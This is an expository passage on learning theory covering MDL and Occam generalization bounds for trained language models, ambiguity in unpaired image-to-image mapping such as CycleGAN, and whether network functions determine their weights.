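where the second term is the cost of recording the errors. With λ = 1 this is the MDL rule. As λ approaches zero the learner insists on a perfect fit, and larger values favour shorter rules. For each λ, Zhu and Srebro found the highest error that the learner can approach as data accumulate, over all codes and all distributions for which some short rule has error η. For λ up to 1 it is 1 − 2^(−h(η)/λ), and a more complicated formula covers larger values. With η at 10 per cent, the formulas give these limits:

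| Weight λ on the rule's length | Worst limiting error |
|---|---|
| Shrinks to 0 as n grows | 100% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 (the MDL rule) | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| Grows like √n | 10% |
| Stays above 10n | 50% |

The ordinary MDL rule can therefore keep overfitting however much data it has. Peter Grünwald and John Langford showed in 2004 that its error may stay above η, and Zhu and Srebro later found the exact limit. Their worst cases all involve noise that depends on the input. If the noise is independent of the input, the rule's error does eventually reach η for any given code and distribution, but no single sample size is enough for all of them. In the last row, the learner gives length so much weight that it ignores the data.

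The first row doesn't contradict the 18 per cent that Manoj and Srebro proved for perfect fits, because the two results use different codes. In Zhu and Srebro's worst case, each input is an endless string of bits, and each rule reads one position. One bit matches the label 90 per cent of the time. The others are poor predictors, but there are infinitely many of them, so one will match the whole sample by chance. A learner that requires a perfect fit will choose that one, because this code has no rule that combines the good bit with a list of its exceptions. A general programming language can always express such a combination, using about h(η) bits per example, and this keeps the shortest program from being much worse than the target.

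### Bounds for trained networks

Getting a useful Occam bound for a real network requires a short description of the network. A network with a hundred million weights at 16 bits each takes up 1.6 billion bits. If it fits a million labelled images, the bound on its error is about 1,100, even though error cannot exceed 1. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it is no better than random guessing. But the theorem accepts any code the learner fixes in advance, including a compression program's file format, so a network that still fits the data after heavy compression can have a non-vacuous bound. Researchers first obtained such bounds for image classifiers.

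Language models, which assign probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), posed two more problems. The square-root bound requires the loss to have a maximum, but their log loss has none. Mixing a small share of uniform guessing into the predictions gives it one. The tokens in a document also depend on one another, so only whole documents count as independent examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reported the first bounds for such models that beat guessing, but this required compressing the models so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text.

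Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, then used inequalities for dependent sequences to count every token as a data point. This let them compress the models much less, and they obtained bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models with the weights rounded to 2 bits. The bounds were 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion weights, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion, while random guessing gives a loss of 14.97. The bounds get worse as the models grow, even though larger models predict better, because the code describing a model gets longer with the number of weights. The guarantee covers only fresh draws of the next token after contexts from the dataset, not new contexts.

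Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the inequality by accounting for how much the loss varies. Let C be the compressed size of the model per training token, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and V the number of distinct tokens. The main term of their bound is C ln V, where earlier work had √C ln V. They studied models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. In a typical case with 3 bits per weight, the bound guarantees a loss no more than about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss of around 2, while guessing would give a loss of 11. Their bounds improved with model size, but the main term did not change, because each weight still took up the same number of bits.

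The newest bounds no longer depend on the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training of a "student" model instead of compressing the finished model. A "teacher" model learns from real data. At each step, the student generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed, the teacher accepts one, and the student trains on it. The acceptance rule ensures that the accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution. The student's code records only which candidate was accepted at each step, because anyone with the seed and the training procedure can regenerate those batches and repeat the training. When the student already agrees with the teacher, recording the accepted candidate takes hardly any bits.

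For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, this code needs roughly one bit per weight, and fewer as models grow. With a vocabulary of 50,000, going from four bits per weight to one lowers the term C ln V from about 1.5 nats to less than 0.4. Qiu and colleagues found that their bounds were better than those from a hypothetical 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy. Larger models reached the same loss with shorter codes, the opposite of the pattern in the LLaMA2 results. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the guarantee was best after about one pass. After that, the code grew faster than the training loss fell.

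These guarantees apply to the student, not to the teacher or to a model trained in the usual way. Computing the code's length takes a little over twice the computation of ordinary training. Producing the code itself would take exponentially long, but the theorem only requires that the code exist. The length can only increase during training, so it still includes whatever the student has since forgotten, and the true description is probably shorter.

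Other quantities can replace L. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) derives a bound from the weight norm, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives one from the losses recorded during training. All of these bounds depend on how short a trained network's description is. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not explain why training finds such compressible networks.

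## Matching two domains without paired examples

Every Occam bound assumes that the learner can check its rule against examples with known outputs, but in unpaired mapping there are none. The learner might receive one collection of handbag photographs and another of shoe photographs, and have to turn a picture of any handbag into a picture of a shoe in the same style. It has no information about which shoe belongs with which bag, or what counts as the same style. By 2017 several methods did this convincingly. *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (Galanti, Wolf and Benaim, 2017) proposes that they work because they find the simplest mapping that fits.

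### The learning problem

Domain A is a set of possible samples with a probability distribution D_A, and domain B is another set with a distribution D_B. The learner receives independent draws from each. Galanti and colleagues assume that a hidden variable z, the meaning that the two domains share, lies behind both. For bags and shoes, z might record the colour, pattern and style of an accessory. A function y_A turns z into a picture of a bag, and y_B turns the same z into a picture of a shoe. If y_A is invertible, the target mapping is

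y_AB = y_B ∘ y_A^(−1),

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. The target mapping thus recovers z from the bag and then draws the shoe with that z. Invertibility is a strong assumption, because several shoes may suit the same bag. Galanti and colleagues suggest adding a random component to each bag that determines which of the suitable shoes is the right answer.

The learner tries to find a function h with a small risk R_A[h, y_AB], the average loss between h(x) and y_AB(x) over draws x from D_A. It can't calculate this risk even on its training data, because the data doesn't include the value of y_AB for any bag. Benaim, Galanti and Wolf (2017) note in *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation* that people who train such systems therefore have to choose the settings and when to stop by judging the outputs by eye.

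### Discrepancy and circularity

The learner can at least check whether its outputs, taken together, look like samples of domain B. Adversarial training, the method of *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), does this with two networks. The discriminator receives real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real, while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator takes for real. In the original version the generator starts from random noise. In unpaired mapping it starts from a sample of domain A, so the generator is the mapping h. Training adjusts the discriminator D to raise

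E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(h(x)))]

and adjusts h to lower it, where E stands for the average over real samples y from B and x from A. If the mapped samples have exactly the distribution D_B, the discriminator can do no better than to answer one half every time.

For their theory, Galanti and colleagues measure the mismatch between two distributions by the discrepancy

disc(D1, D2) = the largest value of | R_D1[c1, c2] − R_D2[c1, c2] | for c1 and c2 in C,

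where C is the class of allowed discriminators and R_D[c1, c2] is the average loss between c1 and c2 on samples from D. If the distributions are equal, the two averages are equal for every c1 and c2, and the discrepancy is zero. A richer class C can detect subtler differences.

Low discrepancy does not ensure a sensible match for individual samples. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, point out that a large enough network could match the input images to the target images in any random order and still reproduce the target distribution. They also found that adversarial training on its own often ends in mode collapse, where every input produces the same output. Their method, CycleGAN, therefore adds circularity, and so does DiscoGAN, the method of Kim, Cha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Discover Cross-Domain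 Relations with Generative Adversarial Networks*. Both train a second mapping h' from B to A and penalise the pair if a sample doesn't return to itself after a round trip. Write h ∘ D_A for the distribution of h(x) when x comes from D_A, and Id for the function that returns its input. The full objective, which training tries to minimise, is then

disc(h ∘ D_A, D_B) + disc(h' ∘ D_B, D_A) + R_A[h' ∘ h, Id] + R_B[h ∘ h', Id].

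CycleGAN gives the circularity terms ten times the weight of the adversarial terms. When Zhu and colleagues used it to turn maps into aerial photographs, human judges mistook its pictures for real ones in about 27 per cent of trials, compared with no more than 3 per cent for any of the four other unpaired methods they tested. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) uses the same approach to translate one language model's text embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents passages, into another's.

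### Why the objective does not determine the mapping

Suppose half of the bags and half of the shoes are striped, and the rest have a checkerboard pattern. The target mapping keeps the pattern. Galanti and colleagues ask why training doesn't produce a mapping that turns striped bags into checkerboard shoes and checkerboard bags into striped shoes. Half of the resulting shoes would still be striped, so a discriminator couldn't distinguish them from real shoes. The return mapping would swap the patterns back, so it would recover every original bag.

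The same construction works for any invertible function Π that rearranges the samples of B and leaves their distribution unchanged, so that Π ∘ D_B = D_B. Take a pair h and h' for which the objective is zero, and replace h with Π ∘ h and h' with h' ∘ Π^(−1). All four terms remain zero:

- Π ∘ h ∘ D_A = Π ∘ D_B = D_B, so the mapped bags still have the distribution of shoes.
- h' ∘ Π^(−1) ∘ D_B = h' ∘ D_B = D_A, because undoing Π also leaves D_B unchanged.
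- (h' ∘ Π^(−1)) ∘ (Π ∘ h) = h' ∘ h = Id, so every bag returns to itself.
- (Π ∘ h) ∘ (h' ∘ Π^(−1)) = Π ∘ Id ∘ Π^(−1) = Id, so every shoe does too.

If h and h' fit only approximately, the last term can grow by at most the factor by which Π stretches distances. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) also proves the converse, that any two perfect solutions are related by exactly one distribution-preserving rearrangement. Among mappings with zero discrepancy, circularity therefore excludes only those that are many-to-one.

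Many such rearrangements exist. The function that takes x to c − x leaves the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to c unchanged, and so does swapping any two non-overlapping subintervals of equal length. Rotations leave a round Gaussian distribution unchanged. Since images vary continuously in things like lighting and the size of objects, Moriakov and colleagues conclude that image domains have rearrangements too. To test whether a network would learn one, they trained a CycleGAN to translate a standard collection of handwritten digits into itself. The natural solution is to leave each digit alone, but the network tended to permute them, for instance swapping 2s and 6s. Zhu and colleagues had already seen milder cases. CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings when labelling photographs, and it often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs taken at sunset.

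A good discriminator can detect that a mapping has exchanged the patterns if one pattern is more common than the other, in the same proportions in both domains. If 60 per cent of the bags and 60 per cent of the shoes are striped, for example, exchanging the patterns makes only 40 per cent of the mapped shoes striped. Galanti and colleagues doubt that this explains why the methods succeed, because nobody collects pictures of bags and shoes so as to match the proportions of every such property. Proportions that differ between the domains can even favour the wrong mapping. If 60 per cent of the bags but only 40 per cent of the shoes are striped, exchanging the patterns gives the right proportion of striped shoes, while keeping them gives too many.

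Collecting more samples doesn't help either. The learner finds out more about D_A and D_B, but h and Π ∘ h fit these distributions equally well. Galanti, Benaim and Wolf (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs*, assume that the learner knows both distributions completely, and the ambiguity is just as large. In the modulo-19 problem, each new observation would have eliminated eighteen nineteenths of the remaining functions, whereas here another shoe eliminates none of the rearranged mappings. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, describe the problem as ill-posed unless the learner has further information or can assume something about the structure of the mapping.

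### The simplicity hypothesis

Many mappings satisfy the objective, so something else must explain why DiscoGAN and CycleGAN so often find a sensible one. Galanti and colleagues propose the simplicity hypothesis, that the least complex mapping with low discrepancy approximates the target mapping. They measure complexity by depth, the number of layers a network needs to compute the mapping. For a given tolerance ε0, the minimal-complexity mappings are the least complex mappings with a discrepancy of ε0 or less.

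They expect the target to be among these mappings because rearranging samples takes extra work. A network that turns striped bags into striped shoes can keep the pattern, while a network that exchanges patterns presumably has to recognise each one, remove it and draw the other. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the algebra, which treats the two mappings symmetrically. If g = Π ∘ h, then h = Π^(−1) ∘ g, so either can count as the rearranged version of the other. As with green and grue, one is simpler only relative to a language. Here the language is network layers, and only experiments can show whether meaning-preserving mappings are short in it.

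The hypothesis also needs a reason why training would end at a minimal mapping, since no term in the objective rewards shallow networks. Galanti and colleagues suggest that researchers had unintentionally settled on "goldilock architectures", which are complex enough to achieve low discrepancy but too simple to represent non-minimal mappings. DiscoGAN fits this suggestion, with eight or ten layers depending on the dataset, though engineers adjust depth for many reasons. If they did so by looking at the outputs, their own sense of which shoe goes with which bag influenced the choice, which gave the learner a little information about the pairing that wasn't in its training data.

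Benaim and colleagues give a version of the hypothesis that doesn't depend on counting layers. They consider a family of hypothesis classes, such as one class for each network architecture. A target mapping has the Occam's razor property if every class that contains a mapping with a discrepancy of at most ε1 also contains a mapping within ε2 of the target. The smallest class that contains such a low-discrepancy mapping must therefore also contain a good approximation to the target. Several quite different mappings can have the property at once.

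Galanti and colleagues derive three predictions from the simplicity hypothesis. First, if the network is small enough, adversarial training in the target domain should be enough to find a meaning-preserving mapping, even without circularity. Second, depth should need careful tuning, because a network with too few layers can't reproduce domain B and one with too many can learn rearranged mappings. They consider this surprising, since extra depth does much less harm in supervised learning. Third, there should be few low-complexity density-preserving mappings, which are functions Π with disc(Π ∘ D, D) ≤ ε0, the approximate counterparts of the rearrangements in the proof above. This matters because, under an assumption about network weights, the number of essentially different minimal-complexity mappings cannot exceed the number of density-preserving mappings of up to twice that complexity.

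### Two line segments

Galanti and colleagues illustrate the hypothesis with a case that can be solved completely. Domain A consists of the points (x, 0.5) and domain B of the points (x, 2), with x uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in both. The target mapping takes (x, 0.5) to (x, 2). Exchanging subintervals of x gives infinitely many other mappings for which the full objective is also zero.

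Now suppose that the network has a single layer of two units, h(v) = σ_a(Wv + b). Here W is a two-by-two table of weights, and σ_a is the Leaky ReLU, which leaves non-negative numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a positive constant a. For the input (x, 0.5), the two outputs are

σ_a(w11·x + w12/2 + b1) and σ_a(w21·x + w22/2 + b2).

The Leaky ReLU never changes the sign of a number. Since no point of B has a negative coordinate, the expressions in brackets can't be negative, and σ_a leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. The layer must therefore operate in its linear regime to land in B, so each output is a straight-line function of x.

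The second output has to be 2 for every x, so w21 = 0 and w22 = 4 − 2b2. The first output has the form px + q, with p = w11 and q = w12/2 + b1. It spreads a segment of length 1 evenly over a length of |p|, so p must be 1 or −1. If p = 1, the outputs run from q to q + 1, which means that q = 0 and w12 = −2b1. If p = −1, they run from q down to q − 1, which means that q = 1 and w12 = 2 − 2b1. Only two mappings survive:

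| Mapping | First row of W | Second row of W |
|---|---|---|
| (x, 0.5) to (x, 2) | 1, −2b1 | 0, 4 − 2b2 |
| (x, 0.5) to (1 − x, 2) | −1, 2 − 2b1 | 0, 4 − 2b2 |

The second matrix as published has 1 − 2b1 in the upper right corner, apparently a misprint. Substituting it gives 0.5 − x, which is negative on half of the segment. The example's conclusion is still correct. Because b1 and b2 are free, infinitely many weight settings compute each mapping, but these settings may give different outputs for points outside domain A.

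The example is limited evidence for the power of small networks, because circularity, if training satisfied it exactly, would leave the same two mappings at any network size. Leaky ReLU networks compute continuous functions, and a continuous one-to-one function on an interval must either rise throughout or fall throughout. The only such functions that keep the distribution uniform are x and 1 − x. The small layer makes circularity unnecessary, in line with the first prediction. With one more layer of two units, a network could compute the function that rises as 2x up to the midpoint and then falls as 2 − 2x, which also has zero discrepancy but sends two points to almost every output. Larger networks can also come close to exchanging subintervals, with steep joins where the exact mapping jumps, and real training satisfies its constraints only approximately. In two or more dimensions, the limit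 on size matters more, because continuity and circularity don't exclude smooth rearrangements such as rotations.

Minimality doesn't distinguish x from 1 − x. Both take one layer, have zero discrepancy and are exactly invertible. The target is x only because the person who set the problem chose it, and the samples don't show which map was chosen. A learner that ends up with 1 − x also does worse than random matching, since its outputs are on average 1/2 away from the correct points, compared with 1/3 for random matching.

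Benaim and colleagues found the same twofold ambiguity in an example where the layer leaves its linear regime. Their domain A is the diagonal segment of points (x, x) with x between −1 and 1, and their domain B is an L shape made of the segments from 0 to 1 on the two axes. A layer of two ordinary ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, outputs max(px, 0) and max(qx, 0). To cover both arms of the L evenly, one of p and q must be 1 and the other −1. The layer can therefore send the positive half of the diagonal to the horizontal arm and the negative half to the vertical arm, or the other way round.

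The reversal in the first example adds no complexity because it is a linear operation that a layer can absorb into its weights. Galanti and colleagues expect a similar ambiguity wherever a linear operation leaves the distribution of values at some intermediate stage of the mapping unchanged. They compare it to a result that Kim and colleagues reported for DiscoGAN. The model was trained on two sets of computer-rendered cars seen from angles between −75 and 75 degrees. It matched the angles closely but reversed them, so the translated cars were mirror images of what they should have been. With faces, some outputs had the same orientation as the input and others had the opposite one.

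One matched pair would settle the line-segment example. If the learner knows that (0.2, 0.5) corresponds to (0.2, 2), it can rule out 1 − x. Shrestha and colleagues prove that one pair is also enough in a much wider class of problems, if each input coordinate influences the outputs in a suitably sparse pattern.

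## Defining complexity for compositions of networks

The argument that few minimal-complexity mappings exist composes one mapping with the inverse of another, so it depends on how complex f ∘ g can be given C(f) and C(g). A network that computes g and then f is as deep as the two networks together. But f may undo some or all of what g did, in which case a much shallower network computes the same function and C(f ∘ g) is less than C(f) + C(g).

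### What composition does to complexity

If a network has one unit per layer, no added constants, and a Leaky ReLU that halves negative numbers, it multiplies positive inputs by one constant and negative inputs by another. The ratio of the function it computes is the second constant divided by the first. Each layer can only halve or double this ratio, so a function with a ratio of 1/8 needs three layers. Composing two increasing functions multiplies their ratios. If f and g both have a ratio of 1/8, then f ∘ g has a ratio of 1/64 and needs six layers. If g has a ratio of 8 instead, it still needs three layers, but f ∘ g has a ratio of 1, so it multiplies every input by the same constant. The complexity of a composition can thus be as low as zero or as high as C(f) + C(g).

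Networks add a further difficulty, because many weight settings compute the same function. Suppose a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to 100.01. Reordering the units of a layer doesn't change the function either, and 100 units have about 10^158 possible orders. A measure of the function's own complexity therefore has to take the minimum over all networks that compute that function.

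Kolmogorov complexity takes such a minimum over programs, and it satisfies

K(f ∘ g) ≤ K(f) + K(g) + c,

because a program can contain the programs for f and g and a short instruction to run them in turn. For a lower bound, write f as (f ∘ g) ∘ g^(−1), which gives K(f) ≤ K(f ∘ g) + K(g^(−1)) + c. If g is an invertible function on finite strings, a program for g is easy to turn into one for its inverse, which tries every input until g returns the required output. K(g^(−1)) is therefore at most a constant larger than K(g). When f is invertible too, K(f ∘ g) lies between |K(f) − K(g)| and K(f) + K(g), apart from constants. The search can take an extremely long time, as when g multiplies two large primes and the inverse has to factor their product, but K ignores running time.

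Galanti and colleagues point out that the usual measures from statistical learning theory don't help because they rate classes of functions, not individual functions. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is, roughly, how well the best function in the class can match random labels on average. Any single function, treated as a class, has zero complexity by both measures, because it cannot label even one input in two ways and its correlation with random labels averages zero.

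### Counting layers

Galanti and colleagues use a stratified complexity model, which builds functions by composing invertible primitives from a given set. The complexity of a function is the smallest number of primitives needed to produce it. For networks, each primitive is a layer of the form W2 ∘ σ ∘ W1, where W1 and W2 are invertible M-by-M weight matrices and σ is a Leaky ReLU with constant a > 0 and a ≠ 1. All layers have the same width M and no biases b. C(f) is the number of layers in the shallowest network that computes f, and any such network is a minimal decomposition of f. Invertible linear functions have complexity zero because a neighbouring layer can absorb them into its own weight matrix.

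In this model a function and its inverse always have the same complexity. The proof begins with the Leaky ReLU, whose inverse is

σ^(−1)(y) = −σ(−y/a).

With a = 1/2, for example, σ turns −6 into −3. To recover −6, divide −3 by 1/2 and change the sign, which gives 6, then apply σ, which leaves 6 alone, and change the sign again. The inverse of a whole layer follows:

(W2 ∘ σ ∘ W1)^(−1) = (−W1^(−1)) ∘ σ ∘ (−W2^(−1)/a).

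The inverse of a layer is another layer of the same form, so inverting a network's n layers in reverse order gives an n-layer network for the inverse function. This means C(f^(−1)) ≤ C(f). Applying the same inequality to f^(−1) gives C(f) ≤ C(f^(−1)), so the two are equal. The proof doesn't work for the ordinary ReLU, which has no inverse because it turns every negative number into zero.

The argument used for K now gives bounds without any constants:

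|C(f) − C(g)| ≤ C(f ∘ g) ≤ C(f) + C(g).

The one-unit networks reach both ends of the range. Ratios of 1/8 and 1/4 multiply to 1/32, which takes five layers. Ratios of 1/8 and 4 multiply to 1/2, which takes one layer.

### From two mappings to one rearrangement

Let h1 and h2 be two minimal-complexity mappings from domain A (here, bags) to domain B (shoes), each with complexity C. The function h2^(−1) ∘ h1 uses h1 to turn a bag into a shoe, then uses the inverse of h2 to turn that shoe back into a bag. Since both mappings approximately reproduce the distribution of shoes, the distribution of the resulting bags differs from the original by at most 2ε0. The combined function is therefore a density-preserving mapping of A. Its complexity is at most 2C, because the inverse of h2 needs no more layers than h2.

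If we keep h2 fixed, each h1 gives a different density-preserving mapping, so if there are few density-preserving mappings of complexity up to 2C, there are also few minimal-complexity mappings. The lower bound on composition leads to the same conclusion, because if a rearrangement Π needs more than 2C layers, then h2 ∘ Π needs more than C and can't be minimal. For example, when the minimal mappings have six layers, only rearrangements of up to twelve layers can turn one into another.

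For example, let A be the uniform distribution from −1 to 1, and let B have half of its points spread evenly from −1/4 to 0 and the other half from 0 to 1. Among the one-unit networks with a = 1/2, exactly two functions map A to B, and both need two layers. The first keeps positive numbers unchanged and divides negative numbers by four. The second changes the sign of its input and then applies the first. Applying one function and then the inverse of the other turns x into −x, which is linear and so has complexity zero. The only functions in this model that preserve A are x and −x, so there are as many mappings from A to B as rearrangements of A.

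Real networks need a more careful way of counting, because a tiny change to any weight gives a slightly different function and there are infinitely many such changes. Galanti and colleagues therefore count groups of similar functions. The covering number N of a set is the smallest number of groups into which one can divide it so that any two members of a group are similar. Their theorem states that

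N(minimal-complexity mappings from A to B) ≤ the smaller of N(DPM_A) and N(DPM_B),

where DPM_A and DPM_B are the density-preserving mappings of each domain that have complexity 2C and a discrepancy barely above 2ε0. On the left, two functions are similar if they differ by at most ε1, and on the right by at most ε2. The tolerances must satisfy ε0 < ε1/4 and ε2 < ε1 − 4ε0.

The proof makes three assumptions. The first is identifiability, which means that a function determines the weights of its minimal decompositions up to harmless changes. The second is that any n-layer network either needs all n layers or can be made to need them by an arbitrarily small change to its weights. This fails for one-unit networks, where a negative weight between two layers makes their effects on the ratio cancel, even after small changes to the weights, but it is more plausible for wider networks. The third,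 which Galanti and colleagues consider a weak assumption, is that discrepancy varies continuously with the weights.

The definition of similarity weakens the theorem considerably. Two functions are similar if they have minimal decompositions whose values follow nearly the same distribution after every layer, regardless of where individual samples go. In the example above, x and −x have the same distribution when x comes from A, so the two mappings from A to B produce identical distributions at every layer. They therefore count as one mapping in the theorem, although they send every point except zero to different places. In a more extreme case, the infinitely many rotations of a round Gaussian distribution all have complexity zero and also count as one mapping. A covering number of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner can tell which bag belongs with which shoe.

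The definition also makes the right-hand side harder to interpret. The proof combines every pair of minimal mappings, including each mapping with itself, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the combination needs all 2C layers. Combining a mapping with its own inverse gives almost exactly the identity function, but the distributions at the intermediate layers depend on the mapping. Near-identity functions that come from dissimilar mappings therefore count as different density-preserving mappings. The right-hand side could be large even if an experiment found that only the identity function preserves a domain.

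Comparing functions by their outputs avoids both problems and shortens the proof. Fix one minimal mapping g, and pair every other minimal mapping f with the rearrangement g^(−1) ∘ f. Suppose two rearrangements differ by at most δ on average over samples from A. Applying g to both shows that the corresponding mappings differ by at most Lδ on average, where L is the largest factor by which g stretches distances. Any grouping of the rearrangements therefore gives an equally good grouping of the mappings, up to the factor L. This proof needs the inverse lemma and the composition bound but not identifiability. It correctly gives two mappings in the example and no useful limit for the round Gaussian.

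Either way, the conclusion is useful only if simple density-preserving mappings are rare. Galanti and colleagues expect them to be, for three reasons. Natural domains rarely have near-perfect symmetries. Exchanging individual samples requires abrupt jumps, which take many layers to approximate. Exchanging larger regions works only if the probability is spread over both in the same way, or if the sample is too small to show the difference. These expectations are reasonable for photographs but unproven. Galanti and colleagues also searched for density-preserving mappings experimentally.

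### When a function determines its weights

The published proof relies on identifiability because it recovers the individual mappings from the layers of a combined network, which is possible only if the combined function has essentially one minimal decomposition. The assumption allows harmless changes by linear functions τ that commute with σ (σ ∘ τ = τ ∘ σ). Galanti and colleagues show that, for the Leaky ReLU, these are exactly the functions that reorder units and multiply them by positive constants.

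Galanti and colleagues prove identifiability for a single layer. If W2 ∘ σ ∘ W1 and V2 ∘ σ ∘ V1 are the same function, then σ ∘ U = V ∘ σ, where U = W1 V1^(−1) and V = W2^(−1) V2. Testing inputs whose only nonzero entry is 1 or −1 shows that U and V are equal and have no negative entries. U therefore commutes with σ, so it only reorders and rescales units. For deeper networks, the best precedent in 2017 was Charles Fefferman's 1990s result for the smooth activation function tanh. As *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) summarises it, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same architecture and, under a few generic conditions, the same weights up to reordering and changes of sign. Galanti and colleagues conjectured that something similar holds for Leaky ReLU networks, and assumed it for every function in their model.

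In that form, the assumption is false even for networks with two units per layer. Let a = 1/2, and let f leave x2 unchanged and divide x1 by four only if x1 is negative. Two layers can compute f without mixing the units. The three weights for x1 are all 1, so the two Leaky ReLUs each halve a negative number. For x2, the two Leaky ReLUs have to cancel each other, and there are two ways to choose weights that make them do so. The table shows the values of the inputs 4 and −4 after each weight and each Leaky ReLU.

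| Weights for x2 | From 4 | From −4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −2 | 4, 4, −4, −2, 4 | −4, −2, 2, 2, −4 |
| −1, −1, 2 | −4, −2, 2, 2, 4 | 4, 4, −4, −2, −4 |

No reordering or positive rescaling turns one setting into the other, because the first weights for x2 have opposite signs. Both settings are minimal, since one layer cannot compute f. The function multiplies areas by either 1 or 1/4, but a single layer of two units multiplies them by three different factors, depending on whether neither unit, one unit or both units receive negative numbers.

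This f is a special case, and a small change to its weights may well remove the ambiguity. The counterexample doesn't rule out the weaker assumption that almost all weight settings are identifiable. That might be enough, since the proof already involves adjusting the weights slightly.

Most of the later research concerns the ordinary ReLU. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed how to reconstruct the weights of some deep ReLU networks from their functions. Each unit switches on or off along a boundary in the input space. The boundary is flat for a unit in the first layer, but a later unit's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier unit's. The order of the units can be worked out from the bends, and their weights from the angles. The method works only if the boundaries cross for every pair of units in neighbouring layers. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit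 Identifiable Parameters*, add that the method establishes uniqueness only among networks that meet its conditions, and that it leaves the signs of units in the last hidden layer undetermined.

Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved, also in 2020, that every architecture whose layers never get wider has a region of weight settings that are identifiable among generic ones. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar removed both restrictions, proving that if the input and all hidden layers have a width of at least two, some region of weight settings is identifiable among all settings. The functions of such an architecture therefore have as many independent directions of variation as there are weights, minus one for each hidden unit. For example, a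 network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights, counting biases, but only 10 directions, because each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function.

These theorems establish that identifiable networks exist, whereas the counting theorem assumes that every function is identifiable. Grigsby and colleagues describe several ways ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries, which are changes of weights, beyond reordering and rescaling, that leave the function the same. A unit in the second hidden layer receives only non-negative numbers, so if all its incoming weights and its added constant are negative, it never switches on and its weights don't matter. If the signs are random, this happens to one in eight units with two inputs, but only about one in two million units with twenty. A hidden symmetry also arises when two units in neighbouring layers are never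 active together, because the weight between them then has no effect. In every architecture with at least one hidden layer, settings with hidden symmetries take up a positive share of the space of weights. Experiments with randomly initialised networks suggested that networks without hidden symmetries become rare as depth increases and common as the layers and the input get wider.

Grillo and Montúfar found whole regions of ReLU networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no unit can be removed. Identifiability also cannot be checked a few layers at a time. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) constructed networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not. This is an obstacle to extending the single-layer proof by applying it repeatedly. In *Complete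 Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) characterise all the redundancies of deep ReLU networks. They translate each network into a formula of a many-valued logic, and two networks compute the same function exactly when the logic's axioms can turn one formula into the other. Some of the symmetries of ReLU networks span three or more layers, which never happens with tanh.

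It is unclear how much of this applies to the Leaky ReLU. Its units never switch off, so the inactive units and pairs that Grigsby and colleagues describe cannot arise, and it may be better behaved than the ordinary ReLU. However, the cancellation in the two-unit example depends on the Leaky ReLU being invertible.

Most of these theorems also compare functions on the whole input space, whereas a mapping from bags to shoes only has to be right on bags. In the earlier example with two line segments, infinitely many weight settings agreed on domain A and could disagree elsewhere. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) comes closer to the practical situation. It gives conditions under which a network's outputs on a finite set of samples determine its weights locally, up to reordering and rescaling.

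### What a layer count leaves out

Neither version of the counting theorem involves the target mapping. Suppose the target needs eight layers and some other mapping with low discrepancy needs six. Then the target is not among the minimal-complexity mappings, even if there is only one such mapping. If the simplicity hypothesis is true, the theorem can make it more useful, since a short list of candidates is easier to choose from, but the theorem provides no evidence that the target is on the list.

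Layers are also a very coarse unit of information. At most 2^k functions can have a code of k bits or less, but infinitely many functions have a complexity of one layer, because weights are real numbers of unlimited precision. A layer count therefore doesn't give the code lengths that an Occam bound needs. Rounding the weights would give code lengths, but the codes would be very long. For example, Galanti and colleagues used images of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and a full weight matrix at that width has about 151 million entries.

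The model assigns zero complexity to every linear function, however intricate. Shuffling the 12,288 numbers of an image into an arbitrary fixed order therefore has zero complexity, although specifying the order takes about 149,000 bits. The discriminator would reject most shuffles because the results wouldn't look like shoes, but it can't reject a linear function that preserves the distribution. The model can also assign high complexity to a function with a short description. A program that applies the same layer a thousand times contains the layer only once, along with a loop and the number 1,000. But in the one-unit model, halving negative numbers a thousand times has a complexity of 1,000.

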